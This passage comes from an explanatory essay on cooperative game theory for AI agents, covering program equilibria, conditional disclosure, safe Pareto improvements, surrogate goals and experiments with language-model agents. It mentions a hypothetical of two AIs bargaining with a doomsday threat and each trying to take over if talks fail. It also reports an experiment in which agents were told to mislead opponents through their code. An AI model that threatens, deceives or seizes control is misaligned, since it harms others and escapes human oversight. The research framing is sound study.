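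In this model, similarity matters because each program's rule responds to it. It could also matter to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that reason this way. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium when the agents have no similarity, and it requires exact copies to play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

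### Why silence can give a secret away

So far the agents have been uncertain about each other's programs. They may also know private facts, such as the strength of an army or the most a buyer would pay. If they can prove these facts, they may face pressure to reveal them all.

Suppose a country's military strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and it wants others to think it strong. If no country disclosed its strength, others would assume the average, 5.5, so countries with a strength of 6 or more would prove theirs. Others would then take silence to mean a strength between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so countries at 4 and 5 would disclose too. The average among silent countries would drop to 2, then to 1.5, until only the weakest stayed silent and others could infer its strength from its silence. Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure Games with Large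 Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits the result to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

Unravelling can fail for several reasons:

- Some parties may have no evidence and no way to prove that they have none. The others can then stay silent and pass for one of them.
- Disclosure may cost too much. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium only if disclosing never leaves anyone worse off than being taken for the worst case.
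- A party may prefer others to stay uncertain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that without the usual assumption about preferences, equilibria range from full disclosure to none.

An agent may also hold back because the proof would reveal something else that others could use against it.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of this problem, which we can apply to Aliceland and Bobbesia with illustrative numbers. Suppose the desert is now divisible and worth 100, and a war costs each side 10. Bobbesia knows whether its army is weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance. Aliceland thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the army is strong. Aliceland proposes a division, and they fight if Bobbesia rejects it.

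A strong Bobbesia expects 60 from war, so Aliceland could always avoid war by offering 60 and keeping 40. But if it offers 20, a weak Bobbesia accepts and only a strong one fights. Aliceland averages 68 with the low offer, so it makes that offer and war breaks out one time in five.

Bobbesia could let inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If Aliceland made a surprise attack on the weak site, it would gain 15 and Bobbesia would lose 25. If it attacked the other site, Aliceland would lose 20. Aliceland would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it would not attack without an inspection, but it would attack after one. A strong Bobbesia that admitted the inspectors would get an offer of 60 and then lose 25 in the attack, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

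Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Bobbesia commits to admit the inspectors only if Aliceland has committed not to exploit the weak point and to give Bobbesia 70 if Bobbesia is strong. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia is weak | Bobbesia is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer, no inspection | 80, 20 | 20, 60 (war) |
| Conditional disclosure | 80, 20 | 30, 70 |

Aliceland's average rises from 68 to 70, a strong Bobbesia gains 10, and a weak one loses nothing. A claim of strength would not be enough, because a weak Bobbesia would make it too and collect 70. If the desert were indivisible, the countries could hold a lottery in which Bobbesia's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war, as in a similar example in Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

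In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player submits a commitment device with two parts. The first part determines, based on the other devices, which players receive the player's private information. The second part chooses the player's action based on the other devices, any information they disclose, and a shared random signal. In the equilibrium they construct, each device reveals its player's information only to players who submitted the prescribed devices. The devices carry out the agreed plan if every player submitted the prescribed device, and if one player deviates, the others punish that player.

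This gives a folk theorem. The possible equilibrium payoffs are all those that meet two conditions:

- The players could achieve them by pooling their information and coordinating their actions with the shared signal.
- Each player, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it.

The punishers may share their secrets with each other but not with the player they are punishing, who might otherwise use the secrets to avoid the punishment. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem for players who cannot verify each other's information. In that setting the agreement must also give nobody a reason to lie, a requirement that can rule out every efficient outcome and that verified disclosure removes.

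These devices recognise only the exact devices that the agreement prescribes. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that judges others by what they do, based on GroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Shared randomness makes copies of the program stop simulating together. The price is that a player who deviates may gain slightly, by at most

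*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If *u* is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is about 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways to stop a submitted program from revealing private information. One is to keep that information in a separate module. The other is to let copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent had refused to disclose.

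Sometimes a country can use a simpler solution and prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Clifton notes that ordinary unravelling then works again. A zero-knowledge proof might allow this selective disclosure for facts stored in a computer, but probably not for facts about an army.

Even with perfect conditional disclosure, the countries could commit to incompatible demands. Clifton also warns that a modest improvement in credibility could make matters worse, because agents might commit to carrying out threats more often.

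### Paying to read the other side

In many dealings, only one side can inspect the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Without further information, Alice declines and neither side gains anything.

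Suppose Bobble now shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI, at a cost of $7,000. She won't always do so. If Bobble always cooperated, simulating would waste money, but if Alice never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both choose at random:

- Bobble defects with probability 7 per cent. Blind trust then costs Alice an expected $7,000 (7 per cent of $100,000), exactly the price of simulating.
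- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble an expected $25,000 (1/6 of $150,000), exactly what it gets by cooperating.

Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates five times in six, because this keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble defects less. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's expected gain rises to $23,750. The arrangement stops being worthwhile for her at a cost of $20,000. Another equilibrium remains, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

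Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. If simulation is cheap enough, such games have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. In other games, being readable can help or hurt either side:

| Game | Effect on the player who simulates | Effect on the player who is readable |
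|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | Gains | Gains |
| Guessing a number the other player picked | Gains | Loses |
| Commitment game | Can lose | Can gain |
| Joint project with a password | Loses | Loses |

In the commitment game, the row player is the one who can simulate:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, so the row player chooses Down and the payoffs are 2 and 1. If the row player simulates, the column player becomes a Stackelberg leader. It can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with Up, which makes the payoffs 1 and 2.

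Two partners can each earn 100 from a joint project, and one of them protects the money with a password. The other would never guess the password, because a wrong guess means jail. But if the second partner can easily simulate the first partner's choice of password, the second can steal the money. Expecting this, the first partner turns down the project.

These results assume perfectly accurate simulation. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose Alice's free test of the AI gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. If Alice were certain that Bobble had chosen to cooperate, she would dismiss a bad result as an error and trust the AI anyway. Bobble could then defect safely, so Alice can't be certain that Bobble has chosen to cooperate.

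Alice can restore the value of the test by binding herself to walk away after any bad result. Bobble then expects $24,750 from cooperating and only $1,500 from defecting. Alice will turn away an honest AI one time in a hundred, and she has to do so even though she knows the test is probably wrong.

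## How safe Pareto improvements combine these abilities

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves every player at least as well off as under default play, but each player must be willing to do its part. Binding instructions and a comparison of program texts are enough to secure that willingness. Some designs also need shared randomness or a close reading of the other side's code, while others need only a commitment by one player, or promises that a court could check.

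### Safe Pareto improvements as program equilibria

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can carry out any SPI in a program equilibrium if default play gives each of them at least the minimax payoff. Their proof adds one instruction to the programming language, "play this game", which passes a game to the representative and returns the action the representative picks. The player doesn't need to know how the representative decides.

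Every player submits the same text, as in Tennenholtz's construction. If all the texts match, the representatives play the improved game Γˢ. A player who submits a different text gets at most its minimax payoff, *v*ᵢ. For any player *i*, therefore,

payoff from deviating ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ E[*u*ᵢ(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ))],

where E stands for the expected value. The second inequality is the theorem's assumption about default play, and the third follows from the definition of an SPI. Nobody gains by switching programs.

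The assumption is sufficient but not always necessary. If Alice and Bob were certain to clash in the Demand Game, default play would give each country −3, less than its minimax payoff of 0. The instruction to disarm would still be stable, because no outcome of the disarmed game gives either country less than 0.

This design needs no shared randomness, though a punishment that mixes actions needs private random draws. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the programs could use proofs or simulation instead of comparing texts, or the players could sign a joint contract.

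### Outcomes that the players invent

These SPIs use only outcomes of the original game, so the game must contain a better copy of part of itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether a game has such an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method can decide this quickly for all large games.

They also consider token moves, where the players decide beforehand which real outcome, or lottery over outcomes, each combination of tokens leads to. In the armed part of the Demand Game, Alice and Bob would treat two "demand" tokens as worth −3, but the countries would actually both refrain and get 1 each. The other combinations would lead to their usual outcomes.

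The players can now replace bad outcomes one at a time. A strict SPI exists whenever the representatives might reach an outcome that some lottery over outcomes improves on, and a computer can check this quickly. The players may need joint randomisation if every good outcome favours one side or the other, because a lottery may then be the only replacement that treats them equally. Two countries can both refrain without it.

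The extra step must not change how much the players value the outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it might do so in Chicken, where drivers win admiration by taking a real risk.

Requiring safety also has a drawback, because it can rule out changes that would raise every player's expected payoff. Suppose default play always gives one player 4 and the other 0, with each player equally likely to get the 4, and the game has another outcome that gives both players 3. Always choosing that outcome would raise each player's expected payoff from 2 to 3. But whoever would have got 4 would lose 1, so the change is not safe, and no SPI achieves the same expected payoffs.

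### A lottery in place of a war

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the desert is worth 100, war lowers each country's payoff by 10, and Aliceland would win 70 per cent of the time.

| | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
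|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 20 |
| Lottery at the same odds | 70 | 30 |

The lottery should replace war only after bargaining has failed, and both sides must bargain as if failure still meant war. Suppose that without the lottery they would have agreed to give Aliceland 75 and Bobbesia 25. Bobbesia accepts 25 because war would give it only 20. If refusing led to a harmless lottery worth 30 to Bobbesia, it would refuse. Aliceland would then expect 70 instead of 75, so the lottery would no longer be a safe improvement on the default.

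The countries don't have to agree exactly on the odds. If Aliceland thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and Bobbesia thinks it has a 50 per cent chance, a lottery that gives Aliceland a 60 per cent chance is worth as much to each country as it expects to get from war. If their estimates add up to more than 120 per cent, no lottery satisfies both, because avoiding war saves only 20 in total.

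DiGiovanni describes a variant in which the agents honour the result of a simulated war. Neither side then has to state its odds of winning, but both must trust the simulation. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program bargains as its owner would have anyway, then improves the result if it is inefficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Meeting in slot 1 gives the players payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they don't meet, both get 0.

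Each renegotiation program contains a default program and a replacement rule. The rule assigns to every outcome another that is at least as good for both players, or leaves the outcome as it is. Suppose player 1's default is "always slot 1", player 2's is "always slot 2", and both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3. Player 1's program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program, which it is.
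2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other. They would pick slots 1 and 2 and miss the meeting.
3. It looks up this outcome in both replacement rules. Both give slot 3.
4. Because the replacements match, it picks slot 3.
5. If they had not matched, it would have picked slot 1, as its default does against the other default.
6. If the other program had not been a renegotiation program, it would have run its default against that program.

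Player 2's program follows the same steps, so each player gets 1 instead of 0. The programs check each other's form and run only the defaults instead of running each other in full, so they halt as long as the defaults do.

Renegotiation leaves both players at least as well off as their defaults would, whatever those defaults are, so adding it is an SPI. This argument does not assume that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way, but each program must be able to find and run the default inside the other.

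The replacement outcome can still be bad. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs leave both demands in place, and the only agreed change is that, if talks fail, each AI will try to take over without using such a device.

### Whether a player gains by renegotiating

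DiGiovanni and colleagues do not assume that the players can predict each other's programs. Each player has beliefs about what the other will submit, which may be wrong, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff. Adding renegotiation to a program can have three effects:

- If the other program does not renegotiate, both play as they would have anyway.
- If the other program renegotiates but its replacement is different, both play their defaults.
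- If the replacements match, the result is at least as good for both players as the default.

The player therefore never does worse, as long as the other program does not punish it for renegotiating. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume it won't, because they find it implausible that a program would treat a renegotiation program differently when the renegotiation program behaves no differently towards it.

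The accommodating program in their example, which picks slot 2 unless the other program's code is "always slot 1", does this by accident. If player 1 puts "always slot 1" inside a renegotiation program, the code no longer matches, so the other program picks slot 2. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 3. A better-designed program would look for the default inside the renegotiation program, but only if its author had anticipated renegotiation.

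### Choosing among improvements

Player 1 would rather replace a missed meeting with slot 1, and player 2 would rather replace it with slot 2. If each writes its own preference into its rule, the replacements do not match and the players still miss the meeting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In their example, the Demand Game has an extra unarmed action. If both countries choose this action, Aliceland can annex the desert peacefully. Aliceland prefers an SPI that uses it, but Bobbesia prefers the original SPI.

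Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can benefit without solving this problem, by accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. In a game like this, any such SPI removes the risk of war, so even a very compliant player gains. But if a player is known to be compliant, it can expect the other side to choose the SPI that benefits that player least. In symmetric games, a symmetric SPI is a natural compromise.

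DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Player 1 could accept slot 1 and any outcome no better than slot 1 for either player, meaning at most 3 for itself and 1 for player 2. If player 2 does the same with slot 2, the best outcome in the overlap is slot 3, which gives each player 1. Player 1 therefore avoids the missed meeting, and it still gets its best outcome, 3, if player 2 turns out to accept slot 1 as well.

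The players also need to use the same selection rule, but they have little reason to disagree over which one, because a player who dislikes a rule can compensate by offering a smaller set.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The payoffs of 1 each are the Pareto meet minimum of the Scheduling Game. This is the payoff profile that gives each player the least that player gets in any efficient outcome. If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, player *i*'s part of it is

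min *u*ᵢ(*a*) over all *a* in *E*.

Here the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Of these, slot 2 is worst for player 1 and slot 1 is worst for player 2. Each player gets 1 in their worst case.

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which players are always willing to guarantee each other this minimum. After a missed meeting, player 1 would add to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 would also get 1 by conceding and accepting slot 1, so the fallback does not reward it for holding out. Player 1 gains whenever the players would otherwise have missed the meeting. If player 2 reasons the same way, the two additions overlap at the outcome that gives each player 1.

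The offer has to depend on the other player's program. If player 1 always included the fallback, the selection rule might choose it even when the players would otherwise have agreed on something better for player 1.

The value of this guarantee depends heavily on the game. In the armed part of the Demand Game, each country's minimum is 0, the payoff for yielding, which is much better than the −3 from war. In the full game, invading an unarmed neighbour is also efficient, because no other outcome gives the invader as much as 5. Each country's minimum is then −5, which is worse than war. The theorem therefore helps only when conflict is worse for a player than that player's worst efficient outcome.

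Players cannot count on more than the minimum either. In the Scheduling Game, tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. But DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can end up barely above the minimum even if their programs renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome in every round. This happens if each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, and so concedes very little itself.

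The theorem also assumes continuous actions, which guarantees that some outcome has the payoffs a fallback requires. DiGiovanni and colleagues say that this assumption makes little practical difference because players could use correlated randomisation instead, but real agents would need that additional ability. If the Scheduling Game had no slot 3, for example, no single outcome would give each player 1. The programs could still give each player 1 on average by using a shared random draw that chose slot 1 or slot 2 with probability 1/4 each and a missed meeting with probability 1/2.

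### Finnveden's objection

The theorem requires each player to be certain that the other will not respond to a fallback by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni reports Lukas Finnveden's objection that the published program encourages harder bargaining, because it offers the fallback no matter how aggressively the other side renegotiates.

Suppose player 2 is deciding whether its program should accept a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 or insist on slot 2. It thinks player 1's program will give in with probability *q*. The table shows player 2's expected payoff, using illustrative numbers.

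| Player 2's choice | No fallback | Unconditional fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the coin toss | 2 | 2 |
| Insist on slot 2 | 3*q* | 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* |

Player 2 does better by insisting only if *q* is above 2/3 without a fallback, or above 1/2 with one. If *q* is 0.6, the fallback therefore leads player 2 to insist on slot 2 instead of compromising, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

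The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only if the other program bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. A player who insists because of the fallback then loses it, so insisting is once again worthwhile only if *q* is above 2/3. DiGiovanni writes that the published algorithm should be reworked, and that the fix appears straightforward but still needs formal confirmation.

The objection is that players may have no good reason to believe one of the theorem's assumptions, though the theorem still follows from them. The fix also makes it more important to verify what the other program would have done in other circumstances, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it is bargaining harder.

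Another assumption is that players commit independently. This may not hold if a player can broadcast its program first, since that might influence the other's choice. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument does not seem to need this assumption, but says the claim needs more precise checking.

Players might also write more aggressive defaults because they expect renegotiation to soften any conflict, much as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers two standards that players might require of each other:

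- **Participation independence:** an agent's demands are the same as if the other agent had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent's demands are the same as if it had known in advance that the other agent would not take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not the other agent takes part, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. This agent meets the participation standard but lacks foreknowledge independence. Renegotiation programs automatically meet the participation standard when players commit independently. Whether players also need foreknowledge independence is an open question.

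### Changes that only one player makes

Some SPIs require only one player to commit. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two robots each choose between two projects and work best when they choose the same one. They share a resource, which robot 1 can steal and robot 2 can guard. Stealing is always better for robot 1, so by default robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards.

| Projects (robot 1, robot 2) | Steal and guard | No stealing, no guarding | Value robot 1 pursues in the SPI |
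|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Player 1 commits its robot not to steal and to pursue the values in the last column. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots face a choice of projects with the same structure as their original one, and both players gain in every row. If robot 1 instead pursued its true payoffs, it would do at least as well on project 1 whatever robot 2 chose, so player 2 might lose its chance of getting project 2.

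Player 2 does not commit to or reveal anything. It only has to see what player 1 has done and believe that robot 1 pursues the stated values.

Player 1, the only player able to commit, could instead act as a Stackelberg leader by binding its robot to project 1 without stealing. If player 2 responded with its best reply, the payoffs would be 5 and 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People in experiments often end up with an equal split, although standard theory predicts that the second person will accept even a tiny share. A one-sided SPI therefore suits a player who expects resistance, while a player who can rely on the other side to give its best reply may do better by leading.

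### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which are added to an agent to draw threats away from what it really cares about, also need only one side to commit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which calls the added goal "meaningless".

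Suppose somebody threatens to burn down a company's warehouse unless the company pays. The fire would cost the company 100 and the threatener 10. The company gives its negotiating agent a strong dislike of losing a worthless file, which the threatener could delete at a cost of 9. The agent is as likely to give in to a threat against the file as it was to a threat against the warehouse, so the threatener prefers to threaten the file, which costs less to carry out. If the agent refuses and the threatener deletes the file, the company loses nothing instead of 100, and the threatener loses 9 instead of 10.

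The agent does not have to change its values in general. DiGiovanni explains that it is enough to respond to a threat against the surrogate as it would to an equally credible real threat that is slightly worse for the threatener. A larger difference can compensate a threatener who doubts that the agent will respond this way.

This difference weakens the company's bargaining position, as *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) explains using the Nash bargaining solution. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. If no deal costs the target *T* and the threatener *C*, a payment of *R* gives them gains of *T* − *R* and *C* + *R*. When the threat is fully credible, the product is largest at

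*R* = (*T* − *C*)/2.

In the warehouse example, the payment rises from 45 to 45.5. The extra 0.5 is worth paying if negotiations would fail more than about one time in 200, because each failure would otherwise cost the company 100. But the extra cost means a surrogate goal is only approximately an SPI.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a major obstacle, because the two sides usually do not know exactly how attractive each threat is. If the company overestimates the appeal of threatening the file, the threatener will still target the warehouse. If the company underestimates it, the company pays more than necessary.

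DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares if a threat against it is carried out, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. A company that sets the demands before giving its agent the goal, knowing that the threats will be harmless, has less reason to keep them modest. A rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it cannot reach humans. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case.

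### Promises that observers can check

Surrogate goals and invented payoffs both require outsiders to know how an agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three kinds of promise that observers can check after the game.

**Disarmament** is a promise not to take certain actions. It works in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both players promise not to defect. In the Demand Game, giving up armies is not enough, because each country would then do best by demanding the desert, whatever the other did.

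Disarmament would work there if, for example, a clash of unarmed demands gave each country −0.5, a single demand gave 2 to the country making it and 1 to the other, and mutual restraint gave each 1.5. Each payoff would be 1 more than half the corresponding armed payoff. The unarmed game would then have the same structure as the armed one and be at least as good for both countries in every outcome, so nobody would have to pursue invented values. Finding such cases in large games is hard, because deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is an SPI is NP-complete.

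**Token games** let the players invent outcomes without changing anyone's goals. The players choose tokens, and their choices determine which lottery over real outcomes they must carry out. For the dispute over a sea passage, the table compares the default payoffs with those of the token game.

| Who sends a navy | Default | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first country | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
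| Only the second country | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both countries | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so both games have the same structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, but the formula gives −4, the expected payoff of an even lottery between joint control and war. If the randomness is public, anyone can check that the countries carried out the lottery's result.

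Token games of this kind fail if the default game has two or more outcomes that no lottery can improve on. Those outcomes must keep their payoffs, and if a formula that multiplies and adds leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged. The Demand Game has three such outcomes, so it has no SPI of this kind.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add the abilities to destroy value, make payments between players, and make contracts with an outside party. The first two cannot help in the Demand Game, because no outcome gives the countries more than 2 in total, but a contract with an insurer could. Suppose that after a clash of tokens, both countries refrain and get 1 each, but each must pay the insurer 4. This leaves them as badly off as war would have. In return, the insurer pays each country a fixed amount in advance. Each country's payoff is now always its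 default payoff plus this amount, so the game's structure is the same and both countries gain.

If the insurer expects a clash one time in sixteen, it can afford to pay each country up to 0.25. The insurer alone has to estimate the chance of a clash and bears the loss if the estimate is wrong.

**Default-remapping** requires players to prove what they would have done by default and promise an action that depends on it. For example, if both countries would have demanded the desert, both now refrain. When every player can do this, an SPI exists whenever the default might be inefficient, even without assuming that any games are isomorphic. But players can rarely prove what they would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest one exception, a player who is known to be planning to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. Renegotiation programs use source code to prove what a player would have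 done.

Sometimes the players need no special abilities, because somebody else chooses the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a friend of Alice and Bob who decides which of two games they will play. If every way of playing the first game corresponds to a better result in the second, the friend can choose the second without predicting how they will play. The same reasoning can help a designer compare sets of rules that each have several equilibria.

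### The justification gap

Showing that an SPI is better than the default does not show that a player should choose it, because a third option might be even better for that player. Oesterheld calls this the justification gap. Suppose Aliceland believes that Bobbesia would back down if Aliceland's commission had orders to demand the desert no matter what. Aliceland would then expect a payoff of 2 from those orders, and would have no reason to give them up just because the disarmed game is better than the default.

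DiGiovanni suggests looking for a change that improves on any program a player might have chosen, and renegotiation is meant to be such a change. Aliceland could keep its aggressive orders as the default inside a renegotiation program. It would then only have to decide whether to add renegotiation, which depends on whether the other side would punish it for doing so.

Oesterheld also suggests splitting the decision into stages. A player would first adopt a surrogate goal and only then decide on its other commitments. Because the surrogate goal would already be in place when the player compared those commitments, the choice of default would matter less. This helps only if the player has not already planned its demands around the surrogate goal.

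### What each design requires

| Design | Who commits | Conditional on the other side | What others must be able to check | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions to representatives | All players | Yes | The instructions and the payoffs representatives pursue | No |
| Invented outcomes with invented payoffs | All players | Yes | The instructions and the payoffs representatives pursue | If a replacement is a lottery |
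| Lottery in place of war | Both sides | Yes | That each side bargains as if war were still possible | Yes |
| Renegotiation program | All players | Yes | The code and how it would respond to other programs | If no single outcome gives the agreed payoffs |
| One-sided SPI | One player | No | The payoffs its representative pursues | No |
| Surrogate goal | The target of threats | No | The new goal and how readily the agent gives in | No |
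| Disarmament | One or more players | If mutual | Which actions players take | No |
| Token game | All players | Yes | The tokens, the draw and the actions | If an outcome is a lottery |
| Token game with an insurer | All players and the insurer | Yes | The tokens, actions and payments | If an outcome is a lottery |
| Default-remapping | One or more players | If mutual | What players would have done by default | If a replacement is a lottery |
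| Outsider chooses the game | No player | No | Nothing | No |

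## Experiments with language-model agents

Recent language models almost always defect when they play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with none of the abilities described so far. In April 2026, *CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and the others almost never did.

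This gives a baseline for the other experiments. If similar models start to cooperate once researchers add an ability, the cause is probably either that ability or the way the prompt describes it. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested, and GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that results from one generation may not hold for the next.

### Predicting what a program will do

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its source code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. The model must predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

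A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made two harder versions. One removes comments and hides strategy names, and the other also replaces nearly every name in the code with a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
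| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

This is far short of proof, but it may be enough to support cooperation. With the standard payoffs, a checker that is equally accurate with cooperators and defectors makes cooperation worthwhile if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

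A real program game would be harder. Nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a reader, and the question covers only the simplest opponent, an unconditional cooperator. A program that always cooperates with that opponent might still exploit the program its reader is about to submit.

### Writing programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function, which received the other function's current source code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new versions, for ten versions in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of agents.

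The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Each agent had one of three kinds of instructions. Some agents only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, while defending themselves if necessary. A third group was allowed to mislead its opponents, including through the way its code looked.

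All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The deceptive and score-maximising agents exploited cooperative agents moderately, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall. The score-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

GPT-4o classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the other side's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly used feints. One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game simulated a greedy reply by its opponent to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

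These labels should be interpreted with some caution. The classifier also saw each agent's natural-language plan, where the prompt had told deceptive agents to describe any deception. It could therefore identify a feint from the plan, which the opponent never saw.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the other program's moves and ignore its code. The agents still adapted to each other, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the language model adapted between games instead of writing a program that would adapt during them.

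The cooperation in this experiment therefore probably resulted more from playing ten rounds than from the ability to read code. A single-round base game would be a better test, because the programs would have no earlier moves to respond to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the score maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could form a stable population. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three types of agent, so some other program might do better.

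### Learning that the other agent is similar

In August 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether models cooperate more with agents they believe are similar to themselves. The prompt gave each of nine models a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, and defined similarity as how alike the two reason about the same strategic problem. It added that both agents had the same information and were independently maximising their own points.

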